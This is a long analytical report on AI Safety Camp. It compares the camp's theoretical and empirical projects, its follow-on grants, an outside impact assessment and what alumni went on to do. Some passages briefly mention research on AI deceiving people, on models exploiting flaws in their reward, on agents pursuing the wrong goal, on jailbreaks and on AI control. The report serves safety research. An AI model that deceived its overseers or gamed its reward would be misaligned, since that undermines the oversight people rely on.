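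### How can an outsider recognise progress?

Published criticism is useful evidence but can be ambiguous. One reader of *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* objected to treating simulators and agents as opposites, because a model trained on human writing simulates humans, who are agents. The team answered with the chess example. After reading more of the series, the reader decided that the team had already made nearly all the same points and that the dispute was about terminology.

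This could mean that the team had explained itself well enough to resolve a disagreement, or that the distinction made no difference to what either side expected AI to do. Telling which would require a situation where people who accept the distinction make different predictions from people who don't.

Another way to judge the projects is to see who takes up the work. Herrington and Schoneveld both returned as leads, so the AISC10 projects evidently held their interest, but people who have spent three months on an idea are not neutral judges of it. Use by a researcher with no connection to the camp would be better evidence, even if it was only to refute the idea.

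Some teams can collect evidence themselves, as Masaharu Mizumoto's AISC10 team did. It argued that AI should have a virtuous character instead of following rules, and then asked people to judge behaviour in moral dilemmas. This tested the proposal because widespread disagreement would have been a problem for it. According to AI Safety Camp, the participants' judgements about virtue agreed surprisingly often. The agreement didn't show that an AI trained on those judgements would act virtuously, and the team planned to train a model to find out more.

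In the call for participants, Groundless Alignment asked the AI 2037 team to make specific bets and forecasts about AI's continuing difficulty in acting as a coherent whole, and to collect evidence on both sides. Someone who found the underlying philosophy baffling could still check whether a forecast with a date and a clear condition had come true.

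## How did theoretical projects compare with empirical ones?

AI Safety Camp offered 102 projects from AISC8 to AISC11. About 19 were theoretical, and more than twice as many were empirical. At AISC10, most empirical teams ended with a finding that other people could check, while the theoretical teams usually ended with something harder to judge. But theoretical projects received more than half of the follow-on grant money the organisers have recorded, though most of that went to two projects.

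### How many projects were theoretical?

The table below counts each project once, based on the result its lead hoped to produce. If the plan left this open, the table uses the team's later work instead. "Other" covers policy, campaigning, literature reviews, events and practical tools.

| Edition | Mathematical | Conceptual | Empirical | Other | Total | Theoretical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
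| AISC8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21% |
| AISC9 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 29 | 17% |
| AISC10 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 8 | 32 | 22% |
| AISC11 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 27 | 15% |
| All four | 11 | 8 | 47 | 36 | 102 | 19% |

The AISC8 row is the roughest, because it relies on project titles and the headings AI Safety Camp put them under. The AISC9 goals come from *AISC 2024 Project Summaries* (Pochinkov, 2023). Pochinkov led one of the projects and warned that the summaries left things out. The AISC11 "other" column includes one project, led by Jeanice Koorndijk, whose type is unclear.

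Three of the 19 projects counted as theoretical may not belong in that category. Paul Bricman's AISC9 project aimed to detect agents in raw computer data and could have become mostly software. At AISC10, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir proposed a "recursive information market" for judging AI answers that people find hard to rate, which could have become an experiment. Leong's original plan for wise AI advisors was also closer to an experiment than to the conceptual work his team ended up doing.

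On the other side, a generous count would add seven projects:

- Autostructures, at both AISC10 and AISC11
- Kolb's tests of quantilisation
- Mizumoto's work on virtuous AI
- an AISC8 review of how machines should learn from default options
- an AISC9 project that built toy models of agents to help develop a theory of objectives
- an AISC10 project on legal rights for AI

The total could therefore be from 16 to 26, or about a sixth to a quarter of all projects. Ellen's hashiness project counts as mathematical because he planned a proof, but it would be theoretical either way, so it doesn't affect this range.

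The camp's own headings don't reliably identify the theoretical projects. At AISC8, "Conceptualise AGI dynamics" contained all three theoretical projects and no others. At AISC10, the camp put only three of the seven under "Agent Foundations", those of Demski, Johannes Mayer and Matthias Mayer. The other four were under headings for evaluating risks, training helpful AI and miscellaneous work.

At AISC11, theoretical and empirical work both shrank by about two fifths from the previous edition, while policy, campaigning and other practical work grew.

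### What did the AISC10 teams produce?

AI Safety Camp's collection of AISC10 results describes 27 projects. It omits six of the 32 the camp had advertised and includes one, on detecting deception, that wasn't among them. Four of the missing projects were empirical, one was theoretical and one was about campaigning, so there is no sign that theoretical projects were especially likely to go missing. The six can't all be counted as failures, because some of those teams may have done good work without reporting it.

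The next table leaves out the seven practical projects. A project can appear in more than one row.

| Output | Theoretical (6 projects) | Empirical (14 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, survey or submission | 1: trust | 3: reasoning in language models, deception, representation engineering |
| Forum posts | 1: simulator theory | None mentioned |
| Software, data or simulation | None mentioned | 8: AI doing science, Bayesian updating, planning in language models, jailbreaks, virtuous AI, an AI overseer, soft optimisation, human values |
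| Lectures, talks or poster | 3: trust, simulator theory, hashiness | 1: virtuous AI |
| None of these mentioned | 3: algorithms of intelligence, factored space models, wise advisors | 3: differential equations, features in language models, brain activity |

These figures are minimums. The table probably misses some papers and posts, especially from the empirical projects, because their summaries mostly describe what the teams learned and often leave out where they published it.

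Twelve of the 14 empirical summaries include a specific finding, but none of the six theoretical ones do. In one empirical project, Egg Syntax's team invented toy worlds with random scientific laws and found that leading language models could work out the laws by experiment, though not reliably.

Part of the gap comes from how people wrote the summaries. The simulator team reached several conclusions in its posts, but the camp's summary lists only the topics. Demski's team had a paper to revise, and a reader would learn more from it than from the description of his weekly talks. Even so, the gap matters to outsiders, because another team can repeat the test that Syntax's team ran on language models and show if its conclusion was wrong, but can't check a report of "progress" that way.

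Empirical projects can produce clear but minor findings. Claire Short's team found small correlations between human brain signals and the internal activity of GPT-2, an early language model, and said it needed more experiments to check them. Roland Pihlakas's team simulated two people with identical values who relied on the same AI assistant, and one thrived while the other collapsed. The team said it needed more trials to draw firm conclusions. A good definition of trust between agents could easily be worth more than either result, but its value would take longer to recognise.

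The empirical teams were also larger. They averaged about seven people, while the theoretical teams averaged about four and never had more than five. The largest empirical team, Valentin Slepukhin's project on differential equations, had 23 people. Without it, the empirical average was just under six. The project studied AI models that predict the next number in a series. Slepukhin chose this task because it has an exact mathematical formulation, so many people could try different ways of interpreting the same models.

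### Why did the empirical teams have more to report?

Sohaib Imran's team is the best comparison because its question sounds theoretical. The team asked whether larger and more capable language models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change a probability.

Suppose a model gives even odds that an unknown speaker is a doctor or a lawyer. It then reads a sentence that it considers four times as likely to come from a doctor. By Bayes' theorem,

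new odds = old odds × relative likelihood of the evidence = 1 × 4 = 4

The model should now assign the doctor odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If it moves only to 60 per cent, its beliefs are inconsistent. A researcher can notice this without knowing who the speaker is, because the test compares the model's beliefs with one another.

The team turned this idea into a score called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and built a dataset to measure it. It tested models from five families, using versions trained only to predict text. More capable models with more parameters tended to be more coherent. This is a definite answer to the question, but it doesn't show what causes the improvement, since developers usually train larger models on more data too.

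Imran originally proposed to test whether a model becomes more likely to exploit flaws in its reward if its training data describes those flaws. His team therefore changed its question at least as much as the conceptual teams did, but it still finished with a result. It helped that the team could take its definition of coherent updating from Bayes' theorem and concentrate on designing a good measurement. Demski's team had no equally settled account of when one agent should trust another.

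Experiments can produce results quickly. Shivam Raval's team was interested in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. Because control research needs a lot of experimental infrastructure, the team started with a smaller problem, using linear probes to detect deception in language models. It submitted its work to a workshop in mid-February, about a month and a half after starting.

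The team's probes were competitive with asking a language model to judge whether an answer was deceptive. Apollo Research reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes the finding more believable but less original. The team then spent two months on further experiments, such as comparing types of probe and checking whether its results depended on how it had filtered the data. It also won computing time for later work. A theoretical team can build on its early work too, but if its first definition turns out to be wrong, it may have to redo everything that depended on that definition.

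Empirical projects could also get stuck. Alice Rigg's team studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features and leave an error term for whatever they miss. Removing the errors ruined the model's performance on a grammar task, but restoring a narrow group of features fixed it completely. The team suspected that the errors contained intermediate steps in the model's calculation, but it failed to train the tool it needed to test this, and another set of experiments was inconclusive.

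Rigg's team could still say where it had stopped and propose a specific next experiment. Theorists can do this too. The modularity team at AISC6 produced a precise objection to the usual measure of modularity, though it needed months of work to find one.

### Which projects received follow-on grants?

The follow-on grants that the organisers listed in their appeal for AISC11 total $1.378 million. The table breaks down this total by kind of project and by format, in thousands of dollars.

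| Kind of project | In person: AISC1, AISC3 | AISC7 | Remote: AISC4–6, AISC8–9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 270 | 305 | 174 | 749 |
| Empirical | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 619 | 619 |
| Total | 270 | 305 | 803 | 1,378 |

AISC7 has its own column because the evidence that it met in person is weak. In 2022, Ellen planned for it to be in person, but the grants list doesn't give its format.

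The remote editions received:

AISC4 5 + AISC5 49 + AISC6 135 + AISC8 594 + AISC9 20 = 803

One project, on policy proposals for regulating high-risk AI, received all $594,000 from AISC8, about three quarters of the remote total. Theoretical projects received $174,000 of the remaining $209,000. Of that, $125,000 went to the modularity project and the rest to the two AISC5 projects, on balancing several objectives ($46,000) and on pessimistic agents ($3,000).

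Outside the remote editions, an AISC7 project on the argument that nobody can keep advanced AI safe received $305,000, and an AISC3 project called Modelling Cooperation received $240,000. Modelling Cooperation and a $30,000 AISC1 project on bounded rationality are counted as theoretical because of their titles. If neither is theoretical, the theoretical total would fall to $479,000, still far more than the empirical total.

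The empirical total is surprisingly small given how many empirical projects the camp has hosted. One possible reason is that an experiment can end with a paper, after which the team members move on, while people who want to keep working on an open theoretical question need funding. The grants are a poor measure of influence, since the list doesn't include the empirical project that AI Safety Camp named, in the comments under the AISC8 call, as the source of its most famous research. That team trained AI agents in a video game and showed that the agents could keep their skills in unfamiliar levels while pursuing the wrong goal.

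The list is also incomplete. It omits the second modularity grant, of $72,560, which would raise the remote theoretical total to about $247,000. An earlier version from AI Safety Camp totalled only $613,000, so either new grants arrived or the organisers learned of old ones. AISC10 has no entries, but its teams were still working, or had only just finished, when the organisers were raising money for AISC11.

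#### Does meeting in person attract more money?

The table seems at first to favour meeting in person. Two in-person editions received $270,000, all of it for theory, while five remote ones received $174,000 for theory. Adding AISC7 makes the gap much wider.

But this can't show that meeting in person caused the funding. A single project accounts for most of the money in each column, and moving one grant can change the comparison. For example, the $305,000 that AI Safety Camp credits to Ellen's project with Sandberg is apparently the same money that the list assigns to AISC7. Counting it under the AISC10 project instead would raise the remote total to $1.108 million and the theoretical part of that total to $479,000.

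The editions also differed in ways that affect funding. The earliest participants knew more about the field, so they might have won grants even without meeting in person. Their projects have also had more time to raise money. Linsefors pointed out that AI safety funding became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the source of many grants, collapsed. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before AISC8 began.

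A fair test would compare similar teams that applied to the same funders at about the same time, where some teams had met in person and others online. It would also need to include rejected teams, which the camp's list doesn't record.

### Do other programmes offer more theory?

AI Safety Camp is a small part of the market for training researchers. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, about five times as many as AISC11 had. If 3 per cent of SPAR's projects were theoretical, it would have matched the camp's number of theoretical projects.

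MATS's *Stream overview* for winter 2026 labels theory separately from empirical research, policy and governance, biosecurity and several other categories. A MATS stream is a mentor's research programme, which may take several fellows, so one theory stream isn't equivalent to one project at the camp.

Garg (2026) compared the programmes more systematically in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, using the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal research fellowship. Garg labelled each entry with its research themes to see where the field was "betting" on training new researchers.

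A project's theme doesn't reliably show whether it was theoretical or empirical. Interpretability is mostly empirical, for instance, but the modularity team was doing theory when it asked what a module is. An analysis by theme can show which subjects a newcomer is likely to find, but finding the share of theoretical work within each subject would require a separate count.

Public lists also describe what teams planned rather than what they produced. At AISC10, about a fifth of the advertised projects never appeared in the camp's results, and Imran's project had changed its question completely. Another AISC10 team planned to test how safely language models behave in different languages but ended up writing a survey of representation engineering, a family of methods for detecting and editing concepts inside a model. That project would look like an experiment from the list alone, but much of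 what it produced was conceptual.

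## What do surveys and career tracking show about alumni?

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. This is the best available estimate of the camp's conversion rate, and it is based mainly on the careers of people from three remote editions. Holton and Yagudin did not give a separate rate for theoretical projects, and they had tracked too few theorists to calculate a useful one.

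### Who assessed the camp?

The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to carry out the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but Arb invited the two directors, Linsefors and Ellen to comment before publication. Arb disclosed this conflict of interest in a note added to the EA Forum version, but the copy it posted on LessWrong lacks the note.

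The conflict goes a little further than the note suggests. AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organisations its alumni founded, so Arb was assessing a programme that counts it as a success. Holton and Yagudin also chose Leech as their example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. Their numbers may still be right, and several of their choices were unfavourable to the camp. But they published only totals and a few names, so outsiders can't check how they classified each person.

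### How many alumni became researchers?

Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer a survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from AISC4 to AISC6. These editions were all remote, and they were long enough ago for participants to have published something since.

| Step | People | Share |
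|---|---|---|
| Participants tracked | 101 | 100% |
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 | 20.8% |
| Also had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 | 7.9% |

The last step removed people who might have moved into AI safety without any help. It probably also removed some real successes, such as a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp. Some of the remaining eight might have entered the field anyway, since people who apply to an AI safety programme are already interested in the subject. Arb didn't compare alumni with similar applicants who didn't get a place, which would have helped in estimating the camp's effect.

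The survey gave a much wider range. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7 per cent) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. Another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

Elsewhere in the assessment, Holton and Yagudin refer to five respondents who called the camp pivotal, not four. The inconsistency makes little difference, since with five the two rates would be 20.8 and 2 per cent. They considered the tracking figure of 7.9 per cent the most reasonable, and were 70 per cent confident that the rate would be between 5 and 10 per cent if the camp continued unchanged. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find clear cases of people who had changed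 course.

A conversion rate leaves out people whom the camp helped to start sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS made this point in a comment on the assessment, where he said that much of his own programme's impact came from speeding up researchers who might have entered the field anyway. Some alumni describe the same effect. On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for AISC11, JJ Hepburn wrote that the camp had probably got him working full-time in the field at least 18 months sooner. Bushnaq thought that without AISC6 he would probably have found a job in AI safety a year or more later, and possibly not at all.

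If ten people each start a year early, the field gains ten years of work, as much as from one new researcher who stays for a decade. But these alumni were writing in support of a fundraiser, and it is hard to know what they would have done without the camp. Another alumnus went from the camp to an introductory course, then to two rounds of MATS and a grant for independent research, and each of those programmes may deserve some of the credit.

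### What does a new researcher cost?

Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp would have about 100 participants a year and calculated

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (100 × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets from $60,000 to $300,000, which gives four estimates:

| Yearly budget | 10% conversion | 5% conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

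The assessment's summary gives only the middle two figures, as a range of $12,000 to $30,000. The full range spans a factor of ten, mostly because of differences in the budget, which depends largely on whether the camp pays stipends.

The assumption of 100 participants was low for a recent edition, AISC9, which had about 130 besides its project leads, by the assessment's own figures. With 130, the range becomes roughly $4,600 to $46,000, if the conversion rate from earlier, smaller editions still applies to a larger camp with fewer staff.

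None of these figures includes participants' unpaid time. At AISC9's minimum of 75 hours each, 100 people work 7,500 hours, or 750 to 1,500 hours for each new researcher. At the 140 hours AISC11 asked for, the range is 1,400 to 2,800 hours, and the higher figure is well over a year of full-time work. Participants may have learned a lot or done useful research in that time. Still, a programme can look very cheap to a donor because most of what goes into it is unpaid.

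For comparison, the assessment estimated that the Long Term Future Fund's grants for learning AI safety skills paid about $53,000 a year, and that supporting an existing researcher cost about $80,000. It compared that $80,000 with $40,000 for a new researcher, a figure higher than either of its middle estimates. Holton guessed that new researchers were the better investment, but acknowledged that this depends on whether the field is short of researchers or money.

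Kidd called comparing these two costs a "false equivalence" if the field can't have one kind of researcher without the other. He thought a shortage of training and mentorship limited the number of new researchers more than a shortage of money did. He also thought the field needed more people who could lead research projects, and that the assessment should have counted the project leads the camp had helped develop. Holton agreed that counting them would be a valuable follow-up. It would be especially useful for theory, since few people can lead a project like Demski's on tiling agents.

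Further down the same discussion, Holton tried to compare the camp with other programmes using a model that measures years of research. The result depended heavily on the assumptions:

- A new researcher who costs $30,000 and works for ten years gives about 333 years of research per $1 million.
- If each year of delay makes research 20 per cent less valuable, those ten years are worth about 4.5 years of work done now.
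- If only half the new researchers become scientists, and the work of the rest doesn't count, the result falls to about 75 years per $1 million.
- If people also take three years to enter the field, it roughly halves again.

A discount of 20 per cent a year puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, since a result that arrives five years later has only a third of the value. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon might accept that discount, but their case against theory would then rest on their forecast about AI rather than on anything Arb learned about the camp.

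### Do theorists do better or worse?

Holton and Yagudin did not sort the 101 participants by kind of project, but about 20 of them did theory, judging by AI Safety Camp's record of outputs. The main theoretical projects of AISC4 to AISC6 had 17 members in total: four on goal-directedness, five on pessimistic agents, three on balancing objectives, three on modularity and two on side effects. Three more people wrote about memetics, the study of how ideas spread, and its relevance to AI alignment.

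Even the overall rate is uncertain, because 8 conversions among 101 people give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent. That interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes about who would have entered the field anyway. At the overall rate, one or two of the 20 theorists would have converted. The next table shows how likely different results would be if the theorists' true rate were half the average, about average or double.

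| True rate for theorists | Expected conversions among 20 | Chance of none | Chance of one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| 8% | 1.6 | 19% | 33% | 48% |
| 16% | 3.2 | 3% | 12% | 85% |

If Arb had found exactly one theorist among the eight, that result would have been about equally likely whether theory projects were average or half as effective, and it could easily have happened if they were twice as effective. A study would need about 260 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 8 and 16 per cent. The 19 theoretical projects offered from AISC8 to AISC11 probably involved fewer than 100 people in total.

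Arb's counting method may also have put theorists at a disadvantage. It ignored publications from a participant's camp project and any follow-on work, which leaves out people who published a paper from the camp and then left the field. But a theorist may stay with the same question for years. Nothing Bushnaq published on modularity would have counted, for example, although the assessment elsewhere names him as the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal.

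A count of publications is also likely to miss some people who do serious theoretical work, because theoretical teams have often published their results as informal posts, as the goal-directedness and modularity teams did. Of the 101 participants, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong, but only 48 had what Arb considered a publication. (The assessment gives this as 48.5 per cent, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5 per cent.)

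Holton and Yagudin also avoided judging the quality of anyone's research, because they thought it was too hard to do well. They described a field's productivity as

number of researchers × effort × productivity × how well the field assigns people to projects

and concentrated on the first factor because, unlike the others, it has no upper limit. That is a reasonable choice for a short assessment. In theory, though, one researcher with the right definition can be worth more than many who lack it, so the number of new researchers may say little about progress.

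### What did participants think of working online?

In its January 2024 fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp told donors that the external evaluation would compare the impact of virtual and in-person camps, and that the result would influence whether in-person camps returned. The published assessment tracked only remote editions, so it could not make this comparison. Linsefors mentioned a second report, in which Arb would ask alumni how much credit each programme deserved, but it does not seem to have been published.

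Older evidence comes from a feedback form that 21 AI Safety Camp participants filled in. The form doesn't give the edition, but it is almost certainly AISC2. Respondents mentioned Prague, a ten-day stay at a place called Loutí and the success of "the first camp". AI Safety Camp had announced the second camp as seven weeks of online preparation followed by ten days in Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018. Two of the projects respondents described also match AISC2 teams.

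This form is useful because the same people worked both online and in person. They rated each part out of five:

| Part of the camp | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Choosing research topics | 3.19 |
| Online preparation | 3.33 |
| Ten days in person | 4.48 |
| Camp as a whole | 4.76 |

One respondent wrote, "Hard to do math over the internet!" Another found it hard to work over Skype but didn't know how to improve it. Someone gave "proving our theorem!" as the best moment of the camp.

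However, the ratings are not a fair test of today's remote format. The preparation had no project leads, and several people said it lacked structure, clear goals or pressure to get anything done. Respondents rated it slightly too undemanding, at 2.57 on a scale where 3 was about right. One suggested that every team have a clear research question before anyone joined, which is close to what AI Safety Camp now requires. The stay in Loutí also offered good food, hikes and a quiet place in the countryside to concentrate, any of which could have raised its rating.

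One respondent thought that team members needed to meet in person to reach a shared understanding of their project, but not to do the work itself, except perhaps in programming projects. Another recommended that projects without coding should emphasise individual research, with regular meetings for feedback. If they are right, a theory team might benefit most from meeting in person at the start, while its members are still agreeing on what the question means. They could then do much of the later work apart.

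Meeting in person may also affect people's confidence. In the discussion of the Arb assessment, a participant from 2018 said that the camp's main benefit had been encouraging them to see themselves as someone who could do this research. They guessed that this worked 20 times better in person and that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed it. Newcomers to theory could especially need such encouragement, because they may go months without a clear result.

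### How does the camp compare with other ways to learn?

AI Safety Camp has also told donors that it had the highest average usefulness rating in a survey by Daniel Filan, the researcher who had warned the modularity team about its measure. In mid-2022, Filan asked people to rate 24 resources on AI alignment, including books, podcasts and courses, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). The camp averaged 3.4, ahead of conversations with researchers at conferences at 3.1 and an introductory course at 3.0. Among people paid to do technical alignment research, it averaged 3.7.

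Few people can have rated the camp. Filan also multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who rated it. For paid researchers, he listed the highest totals and reported that the rest, including the camp's, were 19 or less. With an average of 3.7, the camp can have had at most five ratings from this group. The same calculation gives at most 25 ratings from all survey participants.

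The comparison also favoured the camp, because people rated only resources they had spent more than half an hour on. People who rated the camp had applied, got a place and probably spent dozens of hours there, whereas almost anyone can try a podcast and find it useless. When Filan asked paid researchers what they would recommend to newcomers, the camp scored 3.0, or about a 60 to 80 per cent chance that they would recommend it. The introductory course and Rob Miles's AI safety videos scored higher.

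The survey is still good evidence that participants in early editions, up to about AISC6, valued them. It doesn't show whether theorists valued them as much as other participants did.

### Where did alumni go to work?

Before AISC11, AI Safety Camp reported that its alumni had gone on to 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. The detailed list on the same page contains 29 jobs, one contract, seven internships, four scholar positions and at least 16 founders. The list also has ten organisations, but the organisers don't explain on the page how they counted 43 jobs.

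About 410 people took part in the first nine editions, so 43 jobs would be roughly one for every ten participants. This ratio is close to Arb's conversion rate but measures something different. One person can hold several jobs, many alumni would have found work in the field anyway, and the organisers list only the positions they know about. They had earlier said they hadn't done a comprehensive survey.

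The camp's role in the ten organisations is also uncertain. The organisers name only three organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. AI Standards Lab began as an AISC8 project. Ariel Gil, who works there, wrote that without the camp he would probably have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Apollo Research is one of the ten because two alumni helped found it, which doesn't show that the camp caused it to exist.

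The organisers don't see every job as a success. They list a position at OpenAI but say they consider such positions harmful overall.

The list gives alumni's employers but not their camp projects, so it can't show how theorists fared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long associated with agent foundations, appears only once, with an intern. Few alumni may have gone into agent foundations, but the field also has very few jobs. The organisers say the list omits many people who continued as PhD students or independent researchers, and theorists may be especially common in those groups.

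More recent sources have added little. In its collection of AISC10 results, AI Safety Camp said that some projects had helped team members move into full-time AI safety work, but didn't say how many. In its appeal for AISC12, it also mentioned jobs and new organisations but gave no new count. Garg's comparison of fellowships doesn't track alumni either.

Someone could now do a better study. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, including over 200 from MATS, and suggests using it to find out how many still work in the field one, two or three years later. For AI Safety Camp, the most useful addition would be a record of which project each person joined, much of which is already available in the team lists the camp publishes for many projects.

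## Are three months of part-time online work enough for theory?

At the AISC11 minimum of 140 hours each, a team of five worked 700 hours in total. That is a little under five months of work for one full-time researcher, at about 1,800 hours a year.

Not all of the team's time went on research. If the team met for an hour and a half each week, and each of the five members needed 50 hours to learn the same background material, meetings would take 105 hours and learning 250. That would leave 345 of the team's 700 hours for research, which is just over two months of full-time work for one person. A researcher working alone would have spent no time in meetings and only 50 hours learning the material.

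The 140 hours are also what people commit to, and they may work less. In its AISC10 call for team members, AI Safety Camp said it had stopped letting people join two teams because those who did usually ran out of time and dropped out of one.

Spreading the work out does have an advantage for theory. Someone stuck on a definition may do better with 140 hours spread over 14 weeks than with three and a half weeks at 40 hours a week, because they have time to leave the problem alone and come back to it. This only helps if they don't spend too much of each session remembering where they were.

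### How long does it take to catch up?

Alex Altair, who worked on the agent structure problem, has led remote theory teams at the camp and outside it. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he recalled that his camp team spent most of its three months getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations. That left too little time for research, though he thought the project still helped the participants.

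He then ran a three-month fellowship at Dovetail, his research group. He chose people who were more invested in agent foundations, one from his camp team and three of 14 new applicants, and paid them $25 an hour. The outcome was much the same. In about 1,000 hours of combined work, the four fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts of informal ideas and two posts with original results, which Altair called small. He extended the fellowship by four months because he thought the same people would now have a much better chance of getting results.

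The fellows had over 40 per cent more time than an AISC11 team of five, and had been chosen more carefully. But Altair attributed some of the outcome to his own inexperience. He had let everyone choose a different project, so they collaborated less and he struggled to follow all four. He also knew of researchers who had, in three months, produced the kind of result he wanted.

When Dovetail (2025) advertised its next fellowship, it estimated that people needed about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas related to the research problems, and more than ten weeks to get results. Its fellows would work half-time to full-time, so six weeks meant roughly 120 to 240 hours, which would take 12 to 24 weeks at ten hours a week. At that pace, a newcomer to agent foundations at AISC11 might have been ready to start research two weeks before the end, or might still have been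 learning the background when the program finished.

Some theory teams start with more background. The modularity team at AISC6 produced two substantial posts in about ten weeks, with a lot of advice from its mentor. Heitzig required his AISC11 applicants to know the relevant mathematics already. The six-week estimate applies best to someone who is good at mathematics but new to the questions of agent foundations.

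### What did participants get out of the camp?

Newcomers can benefit from a project that produces no new theory. In early 2022, Charlie Steiner interviewed participants and mentors from earlier editions of the camp and changed his mind about its purpose. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* gives the rough weights he put on the camp's purposes before and after the interviews. In a reply, Ellen guessed the weights for future in-person editions.

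| Purpose | Steiner, before | Steiner, after | Ellen, for in-person editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing fit | – | 35% | 15% |
| Signalling | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Research output | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| Learning | 15% | – | – |

Signalling here means showing future employers and collaborators what one can do. The columns don't add up to 100 per cent because both men left some of the weight unassigned.

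Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they could have been more ambitious. They wanted to make something they could be proud of, and often the most valuable thing they learned was about themselves. Some discovered that they didn't want to do alignment research, which Steiner rightly counted as a success. Ellen thought the weights fitted the first five editions. Linsefors, who found the post later, said it matched her own view of the camp.

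Steiner was surprised by how little participants valued their mentors, most of whom gave only occasional advice. Theorists probably lose more than experimenters when a mentor is rarely there, because an experimenter can learn from a failed run, while a newcomer to theory may need someone else to point out that a definition doesn't work. The current format partly addresses this by requiring the project lead to take part every week.

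These were one person's impressions, and he didn't say how many people he had interviewed. Many of the projects he heard about involved machine learning. Still, the organisers described the camp in similar terms in *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, calling it "primarily a learning-by-doing training program".

If testing fit matters most, three months can be enough even if a theory project proves nothing, as long as participants get far enough to try the work itself. Much of a theorist's time goes into choosing a definition, finding that it fails and looking for another. Someone who spends 12 of the 14 weeks reading about agent foundations learns whether they like the reading, but barely tests whether they can do that work and still want to continue.

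Ellen replied to Steiner that he and other past organisers believed people learned to contribute by seriously attempting careful research together. On that view, a team can't get the same benefit from a project it doesn't expect to matter, even if the research output turns out to be the least valuable part.

### Does a fixed length favour predictable projects?

Steiner also argued that the camp's length affected which projects people chose. A short programme needs easy projects, which most fields have. A *fixed* length is a bigger problem for theory because it favours projects that take a predictable amount of time. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he wrote that this discouraged the "inherent flailing around of conceptual work" and suited projects more like engineering.

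This can happen even when theory is no slower on average. Suppose an experiment takes 10 to 14 weeks, while a conceptual project is equally likely to take 4 weeks, if the team's first idea works, or 20 weeks, if it doesn't.

| Project | Shortest | Longest | Average | Chance of finishing in 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 10 weeks | 14 weeks | 12 weeks | 100% |
| Conceptual project | 4 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks | 50% |

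A lead who has to present something in April has good reason to choose an experiment or, if they prefer theory, a question whose answer is already partly known.

Short programmes also push promising newcomers towards problems that are easier to reach but less important, according to the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long in-person seminar on alignment theory in 2026. They argued that nobody has yet stated the central problems of alignment satisfactorily, so anyone who must produce a clear result within a few months has to accept an existing framing, whether or not it is a good one.

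They solved this by asking for no results. They told their 30 participants not to work on anything empirical or anything they could make much progress on in a month. At first the participants didn't believe them and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. AI Safety Camp, by contrast, expects every team to present something at the end.

#### Would full-time work be enough?

Adam Shimi, who had led the goal-directedness work at AISC4, set up a programme called Refine to give conceptual researchers better conditions, hoping they would develop radically new agendas of their own. It paid five people to work full-time in London for three months. At 40 hours a week, that is about 480 hours each, more than three times what AISC11 asked for.

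By that measure, none of the five succeeded. Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in building the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

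Shimi blamed how he had recruited, selected and taught people more than the programme's length. He had advertised in places where most readers already thought alike. He also wished he had begun with a quick tour of existing research and asked people to look for as many holes as possible in current ideas about alignment.

Refine shows that meeting in person and working full-time aren't enough to produce a new research agenda in three months. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary theory projects, since very few researchers ever develop a radically new agenda. The participants did write about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme.

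#### Which theory projects fit?

Steiner's argument is weaker when a team starts with a narrow question. Santiago Cifuentes, a later Dovetail fellow, worked on a theorem showing that an agent that can achieve every goal in a certain broad set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, Cifuentes extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. This may have taken longer than a camp edition, but he started from a known theorem and knew what would count as an extension.

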